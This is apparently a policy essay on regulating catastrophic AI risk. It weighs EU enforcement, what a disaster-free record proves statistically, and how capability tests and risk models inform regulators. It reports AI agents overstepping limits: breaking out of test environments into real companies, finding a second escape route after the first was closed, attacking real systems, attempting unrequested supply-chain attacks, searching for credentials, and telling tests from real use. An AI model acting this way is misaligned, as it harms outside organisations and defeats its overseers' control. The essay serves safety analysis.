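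The AI Office first used the new powers on 29 August, when it sent binding requests for information. According to Mondaq, in one set it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

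On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue first, in which the company could offer commitments. A recall would be an odd remedy for an internal model that had never been on sale, though restrictions on a company's other models might put pressure on the company.

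The AI Office later wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) cites in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early November, the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the incident reports the companies had filed did not give the Commission an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Her admission is worrying because no other authority has a legal right to those reports. Her account also fits the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

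In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, to start that month or in January 2027. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a breach or a fine.

The Commission may struggle to go much further quickly. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a large fine could become part of a trade dispute.

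Australia opened an inquiry, and the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI developers. Virkkunen said several American states were investigating too.

### Forerunners or faulty tests?

The two companies interpret the incidents differently. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls, cooperate without permission and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models mostly followed their instructions in an environment that people had set up badly.

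There is a fairly strong case that the tests were at fault. Developers had asked the models to hack, removed the usual safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, left agents working on tasks that none of its models had solved. Anthropic's models had a false description of their surroundings. Both companies say the protections on their released products would have caught or blocked the behaviour, though neither is neutral on this. The damage was also limited. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

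But a badly built test explains how the models got out better than it explains what they did next. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. After OpenAI closed its agents' first way out, they found a second in about a day. In the espionage campaign, the operators deliberately used Claude to attack real targets, so a faulty test played no part.

If these incidents are early signs of a trend, similar break-ins should spread beyond the laboratories. The number of victims and the cost of each attack should rise, and some attacks should involve models running on criminals' own computers. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents. Better sandboxes at OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't prevent either development.

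If the other interpretation is right, break-ins by models under test will become rare once developers seal their test environments and watch them properly. Newer models should also stop sooner when they encounter real systems, and released products should cause few such incidents. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and more work on alignment can overcome this type of risk.

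Developers are now looking much harder for incidents, so a count would be a poor way to decide between these predictions. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. The rate per test run would be more informative. Anthropic's review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Large developers carry out many runs, and at that rate a million comparable runs would include about 43 break-ins.

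Both interpretations are probably right about part of the record. Careless testing is the main reason Anthropic's models reached real companies, and better testing should prevent many repeats. But the warnings about cyber offence look considerably stronger than in 2024, because models have now carried out most of the steps of real attacks, in some cases for spies and in others without being told to attack those targets. The incidents are much weaker evidence about biological weapons or mass manipulation, because being able to break into a server doesn't show that a model can help a novice grow a virus.

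## How much does a record without disasters prove?

A few years without a disaster are good evidence that disasters are not frequent, but poor evidence that rare ones won't happen. The break-ins of 2025 and 2026 gave regulators real cases of cyber offence to study. For biological weapons and other dangers that have caused no known catastrophe, the record so far is mostly an absence of incidents, and both sides of the debate tend to infer too much from it.

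### When is silence evidence?

Absence of evidence is often evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan to the contrary. A man who looks into his garage and sees no car has excellent evidence that there is no car in it. If he glances at the garage floor and sees no contact lens, he has learned very little, because he would probably have missed a lens even if it were there.

A record without disasters is therefore evidence against a risk only to the extent that the risk, if real, would have led to a recorded event by now. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable such a record would be if the risk were low than if it were high. If the record is ten times as probable with a low risk, it is strong evidence for a low risk, but if it is about equally probable either way, it is hardly evidence at all.

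*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the example of Sarah, who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, which tells her almost nothing about how many small ones there are. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are good evidence that there are no small ones. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including why the net has those holes. Public databases of AI incidents have gaps because journalists and volunteers miss things, so the gaps are not evidence that there was nothing to record.

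Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts against a claim only when people had strong reason to expect it. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from missing traces that they had little hope of finding. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. The objection works against an all-or-nothing rule, but not against a comparison of probabilities, in which missing evidence counts slightly if it was slightly expected. Brewer's idea is still useful for AI, because someone who cites the lack of disasters should also ask whether anybody has attempted an attack and whether investigators would have traced it to a model.

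### The rule of three

Doctors have a simple rule for interpreting a record with no bad events, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk per patient is at most about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the upper limit on the risk of death is about 1%.

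Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the three comes from. If the risk is p, one patient escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For more than about 30 patients, the upper limit on the risk is very close to 3/n, where n is the number of patients. Eypasch and colleagues applied this rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% because some surgeons had reported far fewer operations than others.

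AI has a short record too. About 3.7 years passed between March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and late 2026, with no known event that met California's threshold for a catastrophe. If such events happen at random and at a constant rate, the upper limit is:

3 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.81 events a year

This is a rate rather than a probability, since some years would have two catastrophes and others none. It implies about a 55% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. The exact formula gives the same answer, since (1 − 0.55)^3.7 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% standard, the record without catastrophes does not exclude a 55% annual chance of catastrophe.

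Here, "95% confidence" means that if the yearly chance were above 55%, a quiet period this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It is easy to misread as a 5% chance that the true figure is above 55%, a probability that nobody can work out from the record alone.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of 3.7 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out at 95% |
|---|---|---|
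| 90% | 0.02% | 1.3 |
| About 55% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 8% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 68% | 28 |
| 1% | 96% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 2,994 |

Even if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were an alarming 10%, the past 3.7 years would probably still have passed without one. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) make a similar point about drug side effects. If none of n patients has had a reaction, three of the next n could quite possibly have one. Similarly, 3.7 years without an AI catastrophe do not rule out three in the next 3.7 years.

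These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of the risk. As far as anyone knows, no internet-connected toaster has killed more than 50 people since March 2023 either, and the same calculation would not rule out a 55% yearly chance of such a catastrophe. People dismiss that possibility because of what they know about toasters, not because of the record.

### Starting from what people already believe

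Bayes's theorem is a formula for updating beliefs with new evidence. It multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose that in March 2023 somebody thought it equally likely that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 10% or 0.1%. As the table shows, 3.7 quiet years had a 68% chance of happening under the higher figure and a 99.6% chance under the lower one. The probability of the higher figure is now:

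(0.5 × 0.677) ÷ (0.5 × 0.677 + 0.5 × 0.996) ≈ 0.40

The quiet years have reduced it from 50% to about 40%, and the person's average estimate for the coming year from about 5% to about 4%.

The change is smaller if some catastrophes would never be recorded as AI catastrophes. People would notice an attack that killed more than 50 people, but investigators might not trace it to a model. If they traced only half of such attacks, the yearly chance of a recorded event would be 5% under the higher hypothesis and 0.05% under the lower one. The higher hypothesis would then have a probability of about 45%.

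The even odds are invented, like the two hypotheses, and the starting point matters much more than the quiet years do:

| Initial belief that the yearly chance is 10% rather than 0.1% | After 3.7 quiet years, if every catastrophe is recorded | If half are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 88% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Two people who disagreed strongly in 2023 should therefore still disagree strongly, even if both have reasoned perfectly since. This probably explains part of the current deadlock between sceptics and worried researchers. It also means that they are really arguing about their starting beliefs, which must be based on something other than the record.

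In Mengesha and colleagues' method for monitoring AI harms, the analyst reports that the evidence can't support even a rough estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They designed the method for harms with more data than catastrophes have, such as bad chatbot responses about suicide. Declining to give an estimate seems even more appropriate for catastrophes, as long as nobody mistakes "no estimate" for "no risk". Mengesha and colleagues list that mistake, treating missing data as an absence of harm, among the main problems with raw incident counts.

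### How many of those years count?

The calculations so far weight every month since March 2023 equally, but the relevant measure is exposure, the time during which a harm had a real opportunity to occur.

In April 2026, a model under test broke into a real company without being told to attack it, the first known case of its kind. If a certain kind of catastrophe requires that ability, the relevant record in late 2026 is about eight months long, not 3.7 years. If we again start by treating a 10% and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe as equally likely, eight months without one only lowers the probability that the 10% figure is right from 50% to 48%.

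Starting the count earlier, from the announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019, would lower the upper limit from 55% to about 32%. But the extra years add little evidence of safety, because GPT-2 was far too weak to help with such an event.

The danger may also be growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1% and doubles every year. The chance of no catastrophe in the first four years (at 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%) is about 86%. The yearly chance then rises to 16% and 32%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next two years is about 43%. Someone who assumed a constant rate would become more reassured with each quiet year, even as the risk rose. The rate could fall instead if defenders learned faster than attackers, and we can't tell from the quiet years alone whether it is rising or falling.

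For deliberate attacks, the best measure of exposure would be the number of serious attempts rather than the number of years, because an attack needs somebody who wants to carry it out. If 20 groups had tried to make a biological weapon with a model's help and all had failed, we could say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt was at most 14%. If no group had tried, the absence of attacks would be no evidence of how much a model helps. The public doesn't know how many groups have tried.

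This also limits what we can conclude from the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every week without causing a disaster. Almost all of them want help with letters, recipes or code. Although their experience is a good test of whether ordinary use causes disasters, we can learn little from it about what a model could do for a competent terrorist.

### Did something prevent the disaster?

A record without disasters reflects the risk with existing precautions in place. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without safeguards, and safeguards prevent four out of five catastrophes. The remaining chance is 2% a year, so the probability of going 3.7 years without a catastrophe is 93%. A legislator who concluded from this record that the safeguards were unnecessary and removed them would raise the yearly risk fivefold.

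However, disasters might not have happened even without safeguards, so the claim that safeguards prevented them needs its own evidence. Such evidence should often exist. If filters have blocked many serious attempts to make weapons, developers should have logs of those attempts, and the police should have followed up at least a few. When Anthropic banned the accounts of a suspected espionage group, it could identify the group and had a list of victims.

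Comparing models with and without filters can also help. If a developer's filters prevent attacks, people who use downloadable models without filters should cause more harm than people who use equally capable models with them. If they don't, that would be evidence that the filters matter less, but the models could still be dangerous, because something else might be stopping both groups.

A developer cannot consistently cite its clean record as proof that its models are harmless and also credit its safeguards with preventing disasters. The more harm the safeguards prevented, the less the record shows about how dangerous the models would be without them. The record does cover the risk of the current arrangement, safeguards included, so the missing evidence matters when a developer removes a filter or releases a model for download.

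### Disasters nobody has seen

People tend to treat the worst event they know of as the worst that can happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Lucretius problem", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall only as high as the worst flood on record.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a model that insurers use, in which total losses depend on how many events occur and how large each one is. A record with no catastrophes limits how many to expect, but it contains no information about how large one would be. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year could kill 60 people or six million. Similarly, the modest damage from the break-in at Hugging Face does not limit how much damage the next one could do.

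Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on history leaves out the last two groups. This matters less for a new drug, because doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for advanced AI, analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong.

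As a remedy, *Dark Speculation* proposes writing detailed stories about disasters and asking insurance specialists to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind, though nobody had ever carried out such an attack. In one of the paper's AI scenarios, a terrorist uses a model to choose and make a nerve agent, then leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars.

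Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce both panic and complacency, because a vague fear is easier to judge once somebody has written down each step. That seems right, but a vivid story can also mislead, because each added detail makes it more convincing and, strictly, less probable. The estimates would still be judgements, since insurers have no past claims to check them against. The Lucretius problem is a good reason to look for dangers beyond past experience, but not to assign a high probability to any particular one.

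### Would survivors see the evidence?

Nobody would be left to record human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates of extreme natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. People base those estimates on how often such events happened in the past, but only a planet that avoided the worst of them has anyone to count them. A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* explains the idea by imagining many reruns of the world's history. The versions that still had observers today would have fewer past catastrophes than the true risk would suggest.

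Thomas accepts that part of the reasoning but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. Survival is more likely if catastrophes are rare, so the fact that anyone is alive is evidence for a low rate. He argues that this evidence cancels the bias.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented planet. It faces a single period of danger, in which the chance of a giant eruption is either 50% or 10%, and each figure is equally likely to be the true one. An eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. Afterwards, a survivor finds that there was no eruption:

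| | If the chance of an eruption was 50% | If it was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone survives | 55% | 91% |
| Chance that there was no eruption, given survival | 91% | 99% |
| Both multiplied together | 50% | 90% |

If the survivor uses only the middle row, the missing eruption looks like weak evidence, because survivors would nearly always find no eruption in their past. She would still give the higher risk a probability of 48%. When she also counts her own survival as evidence, she gets the bottom row, which is the ordinary chance of no eruption, and her probability for the higher risk falls to 36%. Someone watching safely from another planet would reach the same figure.

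The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case by replacing extinction with a harmless change. It imagines a planet where a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green, so there are observers whatever happens. *A Pin and a Balloon*, by contrast, defends the anthropic shadow against several objections, including one based on the idea that people should favour theories under which more observers exist. It argues that this idea does not cancel the effect, because all habitable planets have a basic level of anthropic shadow.

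Thomas's argument seems better because it uses all of the survivor's evidence. But the dispute makes little difference to AI policy. The shadow could only apply to a disaster that left nobody alive, and an attack that killed 60 people, or even a million, would leave plenty of witnesses. Even for extinction, the dispute matters little because 3.7 years is such a short time. With the earlier two hypotheses, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 40%, and if the shadow removed that evidence completely, the probability would stay at 50%.

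### What the quiet years do rule out

The record is much stronger evidence against predictions of frequent disasters. Someone who initially considered a 90% and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe equally likely should now give the 90% hypothesis a probability of about 0.02%. Even if only half of all catastrophes would be recorded, that probability should be no more than about 10%.

Forecasts with dates fail in the same way. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe before the end of 2025 and another gave 1%. The first thought there was a 10% chance of no catastrophe and the second a 99% chance, so the lack of one should shift the odds between their views by a factor of about ten in favour of the second. Warnings that disaster was imminent in 2023 were wrong, and the people who made them should say so before issuing new ones with later dates.

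A lack of smaller harms can rule out much more than a lack of disasters can. In many kinds of accident, minor cases greatly outnumber major ones. Suppose that for every AI attack that killed more than 1,000 people there were, on average, 100 smaller attacks that killed somebody. If 3.7 years passed without any of those smaller attacks, the rule of three would limit them to 0.81 a year. The limit for the large attacks would be a hundredth of that, or a chance of about 0.8% a year, compared with 55% if we knew only that no large attacks had happened.

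This is probably the best argument a sceptic can draw from the record, but its strength varies between dangers. It is weak for cyber offence, because the break-ins of 2026 are the kind of smaller event one would expect before a disaster. It could be quite strong for biological weapons. If models made such weapons much easier for novices to build, there should be botched attempts before a successful one. Amateurs would infect themselves, suppliers would report strange orders, and the police would find cultures growing in spare rooms. The longer investigators look for such cases without finding any that involve AI, the less likely it is that models are giving novices much practical help.

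A lack of small incidents is evidence against a coming disaster only if smaller incidents usually come first, which may not be true of every danger. Attempts to engineer a virus might fail in the lab nine times and cause an epidemic on the tenth, with no smaller outbreaks before it. Small incidents are also easier to miss than large ones. Still, anyone who thinks a danger has no smaller versions should be able to explain why.

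### Worst cases are not estimates

Failing to exclude a risk does not show that the risk is high. The 55% limit would have been the same if the true yearly chance were one in a million. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations gives a higher upper limit on the risk than a large one, even if the procedure is equally safe in both.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far the limit can be from a sensible estimate. In its example, a dye that doctors give patients before an X-ray causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of them. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has had a reaction, so the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, 12 times the old dye's. But doctors already have some idea how dangerous such dyes are. If they begin with an average estimate of 0.15%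 and are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%, the upper limit falls to 0.11% and their average estimate to 0.022%.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against trying to avoid this by starting from a supposedly neutral belief. Statisticians use several such beliefs, which usually lead to similar results but can lead to very different ones when no events have been recorded. After ten patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the risk of a reaction ranges from almost zero to about 24%, depending on the starting belief. If each year counts as one observation, a record of 3.7 years is even shorter than that of the ten patients.

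Earlier experience could give AI regulators a better starting point, as the old dye did for the doctors. If a regulator treats experience before AI as equivalent to about 50 years of observation with one attack of a certain kind, the starting estimate is 2% a year. Adding 3.7 quiet years gives one attack in 53.7 years, or about 1.9% a year. The quiet years barely change the estimate, which is far below 55%. Critics could reasonably object that AI makes the old figure irrelevant, but they would then have to explain how much AI adds to the risk.

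*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining worst cases makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose that biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control have each caused no catastrophe in 3.7 years. Each then has an upper limit of 55% a year. If all three risks were that high and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 91%. But the combined record also has no catastrophes in 3.7 years, so the upper limit for all three together is also 55% a year, which rules out the 91% figure.

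A cautious estimate of one rate can even make people underestimate a danger. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If her doctors had used the rule of three for the rate of false alarms, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues used all the available information and estimated 5%. Using the rule means assuming that the test gives more false alarms than it probably does, which makes a true warning easier to ignore. A company that made the same assumption about a security alarm that had never gone off before could ignore a real break-in.

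### Arguments that no quiet year could weaken

Under-recording, short exposure, successful prevention and limited imagination are all good reasons not to conclude too much from a record without disasters. Together, though, they can explain away any such record, however long. Someone who believes in a catastrophic risk can say after five years without a disaster that the models were too weak, after ten that the safeguards worked, and after 20 that the real disaster will be one nobody has imagined. Each answer may be reasonable, but if the same person would have an answer like these whatever happened, the belief is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation counts against it.

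Under probability theory, anyone who would count a disaster as evidence of high risk must count the absence of one as evidence against it. In the earlier example, the person began with even odds between a 10% and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe during the 3.7 years would have raised the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 99%, while a period without one lowers it to 40%. The reduction is smaller than the rise would have been because a quiet period was the more likely outcome from the start. When the expected event is very rare, the reduction can be tiny, but it can't be zero.

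Some people fear that an advanced model might hide its abilities or intentions until it is strong enough to succeed. This fear is harder to test against the record, because such a model and a safe one would both behave well at first. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety, but if it is equally likely in both cases, it can't support the suspicion either. People who hold this view need some other observation that would count against it, such as repeated failures to find deception with tests that have caught it in models deliberately trained to deceive.

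Sceptics can make their view unfalsifiable too. They might dismiss a break-in during a test as a faulty test, a break-in by spies as ordinary espionage, and a fatal attack as something the criminals could have managed without AI. Any of these explanations may be correct. But a sceptic who expects AI to cause only ordinary harm should be able to name an event that would count against that view, because it was too large or too hard to explain without AI.

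Both sides could state in advance what evidence would change their estimates. Someone worried about biological weapons might agree to halve their estimate of the risk if capable models are freely downloadable for three years and police and hospitals actively look for AI-assisted attempts throughout but find none. A sceptic might agree to double theirs if investigators confirm two attempts in which a novice got past a difficult step only with a model's help. The exact numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but agreeing on them now would make the next few years without a disaster a better test than the last 3.7 years.

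## What can a regulator rely on before a disaster has happened?

Before a disaster, a regulator can rely mainly on tests of what AI models can do and on estimates of how those abilities could lead to harm. The tests are more informative than a few years without a disaster, but none of them gives the probability of a catastrophe. They are usually enough to justify rules requiring developers to produce more evidence, but rarely justify a ban on their own.

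### One test for each danger

Researchers have run at least one substantial test for each of the four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice.

For biological weapons, the main question is whether a model helps a novice with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test drugs. The researchers assigned 153 novices at random either to use language models from mid-2025 or to work without them. Only 5.2% of the novices with a model completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without one. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't pick a method to suit the result.

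If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages mean four people with a model and five without. A rough calculation gives a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points for the difference. The models could have raised the completion rate by about six points, which would nearly double it, or lowered it by nine. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in the laboratory, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. It also can't show what late-2026 models would do.

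The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to test their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten.

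Ten attempts are few, so the later version's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 26% and 88%. Still, the result shows that a model can complete a long attack. It also suggests why such abilities can seem to arrive suddenly. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would complete three attacks in ten, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would complete six. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, which a regulator could easily miss, would double the number of successful attacks.

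The Decoder also reports that the latest models do so well in the Institute's test environment that it can no longer measure further progress. Until the Institute has a harder test, regulators know only that the models have passed the current one.

On manipulation, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This was true even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

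The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. Coached human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This makes the result a little less sinister, because a fundraiser who quickly provides relevant facts isn't distorting anyone's beliefs. But a model could presumably supply misleading claims just as quickly.

On loss of control, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a September 2026 simulation in which the Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attempted harmful actions nobody had requested. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 cases of more serious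 misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol.

Both findings can be correct, because a model can misbehave less often in one setting and still do something dangerous in another. Socket, a software security company, points out that Astra's good results in the tested settings do not show that it will respect its limits everywhere. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

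### Why a score is not a probability

The gap between a test score and real harm is easiest to see in biology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so it is from roughly the same generation as the models in the laboratory trial. A regulator who saw only the virology test would probably have expected the novices in that trial to do much better.

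Hong and colleagues say part of the difference arises because benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do not measure hands-on skill or show how people use a model in practice. A novice may not know what to ask, or may misapply a correct answer weeks into an experiment.

An unrealistic test can overstate or understate a danger. A high score doesn't mean that serious damage is likely, because security staff at a real company might notice an intruder at step 12 and disconnect the machine. A low score isn't very reassuring if attacks are easy to repeat, because a criminal can attack a thousand companies and needs only a few successes. If the model succeeded against 1% of them, it would still break into ten.

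An accident at the AI Security Institute shows how much the measured rate of misbehaviour by AI agents depends on the design of the test. In July 2026 the Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It reports that in 10 of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's review of its own tests found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, although they count different things, since an unsanctioned action need not be a break-in. Neither can serve as a general estimate of how often AI agents misbehave.

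Neither of the two models responsible for the incident in the Institute's challenge, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available in the tested configuration, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The Institute had switched off the filters that normally prevent people from misusing GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. This is the right way to find out what a model could do for someone who got around its protections, but the results are poor evidence of how an ordinary customer's copy will behave.

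Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment results for Astra show. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. A model that mistakes a real setting for a test can also do harm, as when Mythos 5 attacked real computers after concluding that it was in a simulation.

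Even a perfectly realistic test covers only part of the path to a disaster:

| Danger | What the test measured | What a large-scale harm would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Whether novices completed a laboratory task | Somebody who wants to cause an outbreak, gets hold of dangerous materials and isn't caught |
| Cyber offence | Whether a model took over a simulated network | An attacker with access to the model, an important target, and defenders who fail to stop the attack |
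| Manipulation | Whether people changed their views or gave money after a text conversation | An audience of millions willing to talk to the model, and no equally persuasive opponent |
| Loss of control | Whether a model took unrequested actions in a simulation | Access to important real systems, and people who fail to notice or stop it |

### Estimating the missing steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to quantify the steps that tests leave out. It divides a danger into scenarios and estimates, for each one, how often somebody starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm would result. Its example is cyber offence.

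*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each one into steps. They estimate each step as it would be without AI, then use test scores and other indicators to judge how much AI changes it. Finally, they combine the steps into an overall estimate. Researchers have built nine models of cyber risk this way.

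One scenario that Ziosi and colleagues describe is a criminal group that uses AI to attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a company's data until it pays. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks started each year | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of getting into the company's network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of taking control once inside | 40% | 60% |
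| Chance that the company can't restore its data | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks each year | 40 | 135 |
| Loss per successful attack | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected loss each year | €8 million | €27 million |

The marginal risk is the difference, €19 million a year. AI raises only three of the numbers, each by 50%, but the expected loss more than triples because the increases multiply. A developer who looked at each step separately might conclude that its model gave criminals only modest help.

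A test like the Institute's simulated network mainly informs one row, the chance of taking control once inside. Someone still has to judge what six successes in ten attempts on a simulation imply for a real company. If experts put the chance between 45% and 80%, the expected loss ranges from about €20 million to €36 million. A regulator can use even this wide range to see which question to investigate next.

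*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which came out of a workshop, describes several benefits of risk models. They can identify the main sources of uncertainty and of disagreement between experts, and estimate the probability that a system will cause more than a given amount of harm within a given period. The EU and California definitions don't specify that probability, so a regulator could use a good risk model to give "foreseeable" and "material" a more definite meaning.

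*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also argues that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly", which is probably the best argument for the method. If the model predicts 135 successful attacks and insurers record 50, the analysts know that they must correct something, whereas they could defend a prediction of "significantly more attacks" after almost any result.

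But this works only for harms that happen often enough to count. There is no annual count of AI-assisted epidemics to check an estimate against. Ziosi and colleagues note that analysts may have to rely on experts' judgement where historical data are sparse, and that nobody has properly explored the limits of doing so for advanced AI. They also warn that a single number can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. For example, a figure of 0.37% a year looks like a measurement even if it came from a short, informal discussion among five people.

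A regulator can sometimes do without exact numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that precise measurement is not always feasible or appropriate. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, which compares dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks by placing each in broad categories of likelihood and impact. The evidence on loss of control may not support anything more precise.

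*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach, in which the developer has to write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases.

In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-10-million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A clean record can't confirm that a system meets this standard, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore needs another argument, and the simplest is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. That argument gets weaker as models become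 more capable, and Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Safety cases would probably be most useful for exposing weak arguments before release, because a developer who has to write down an assumption, such as that no attacker will think of rephrasing a question, may notice that it is unrealistic.

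### The Systemic Risk Index

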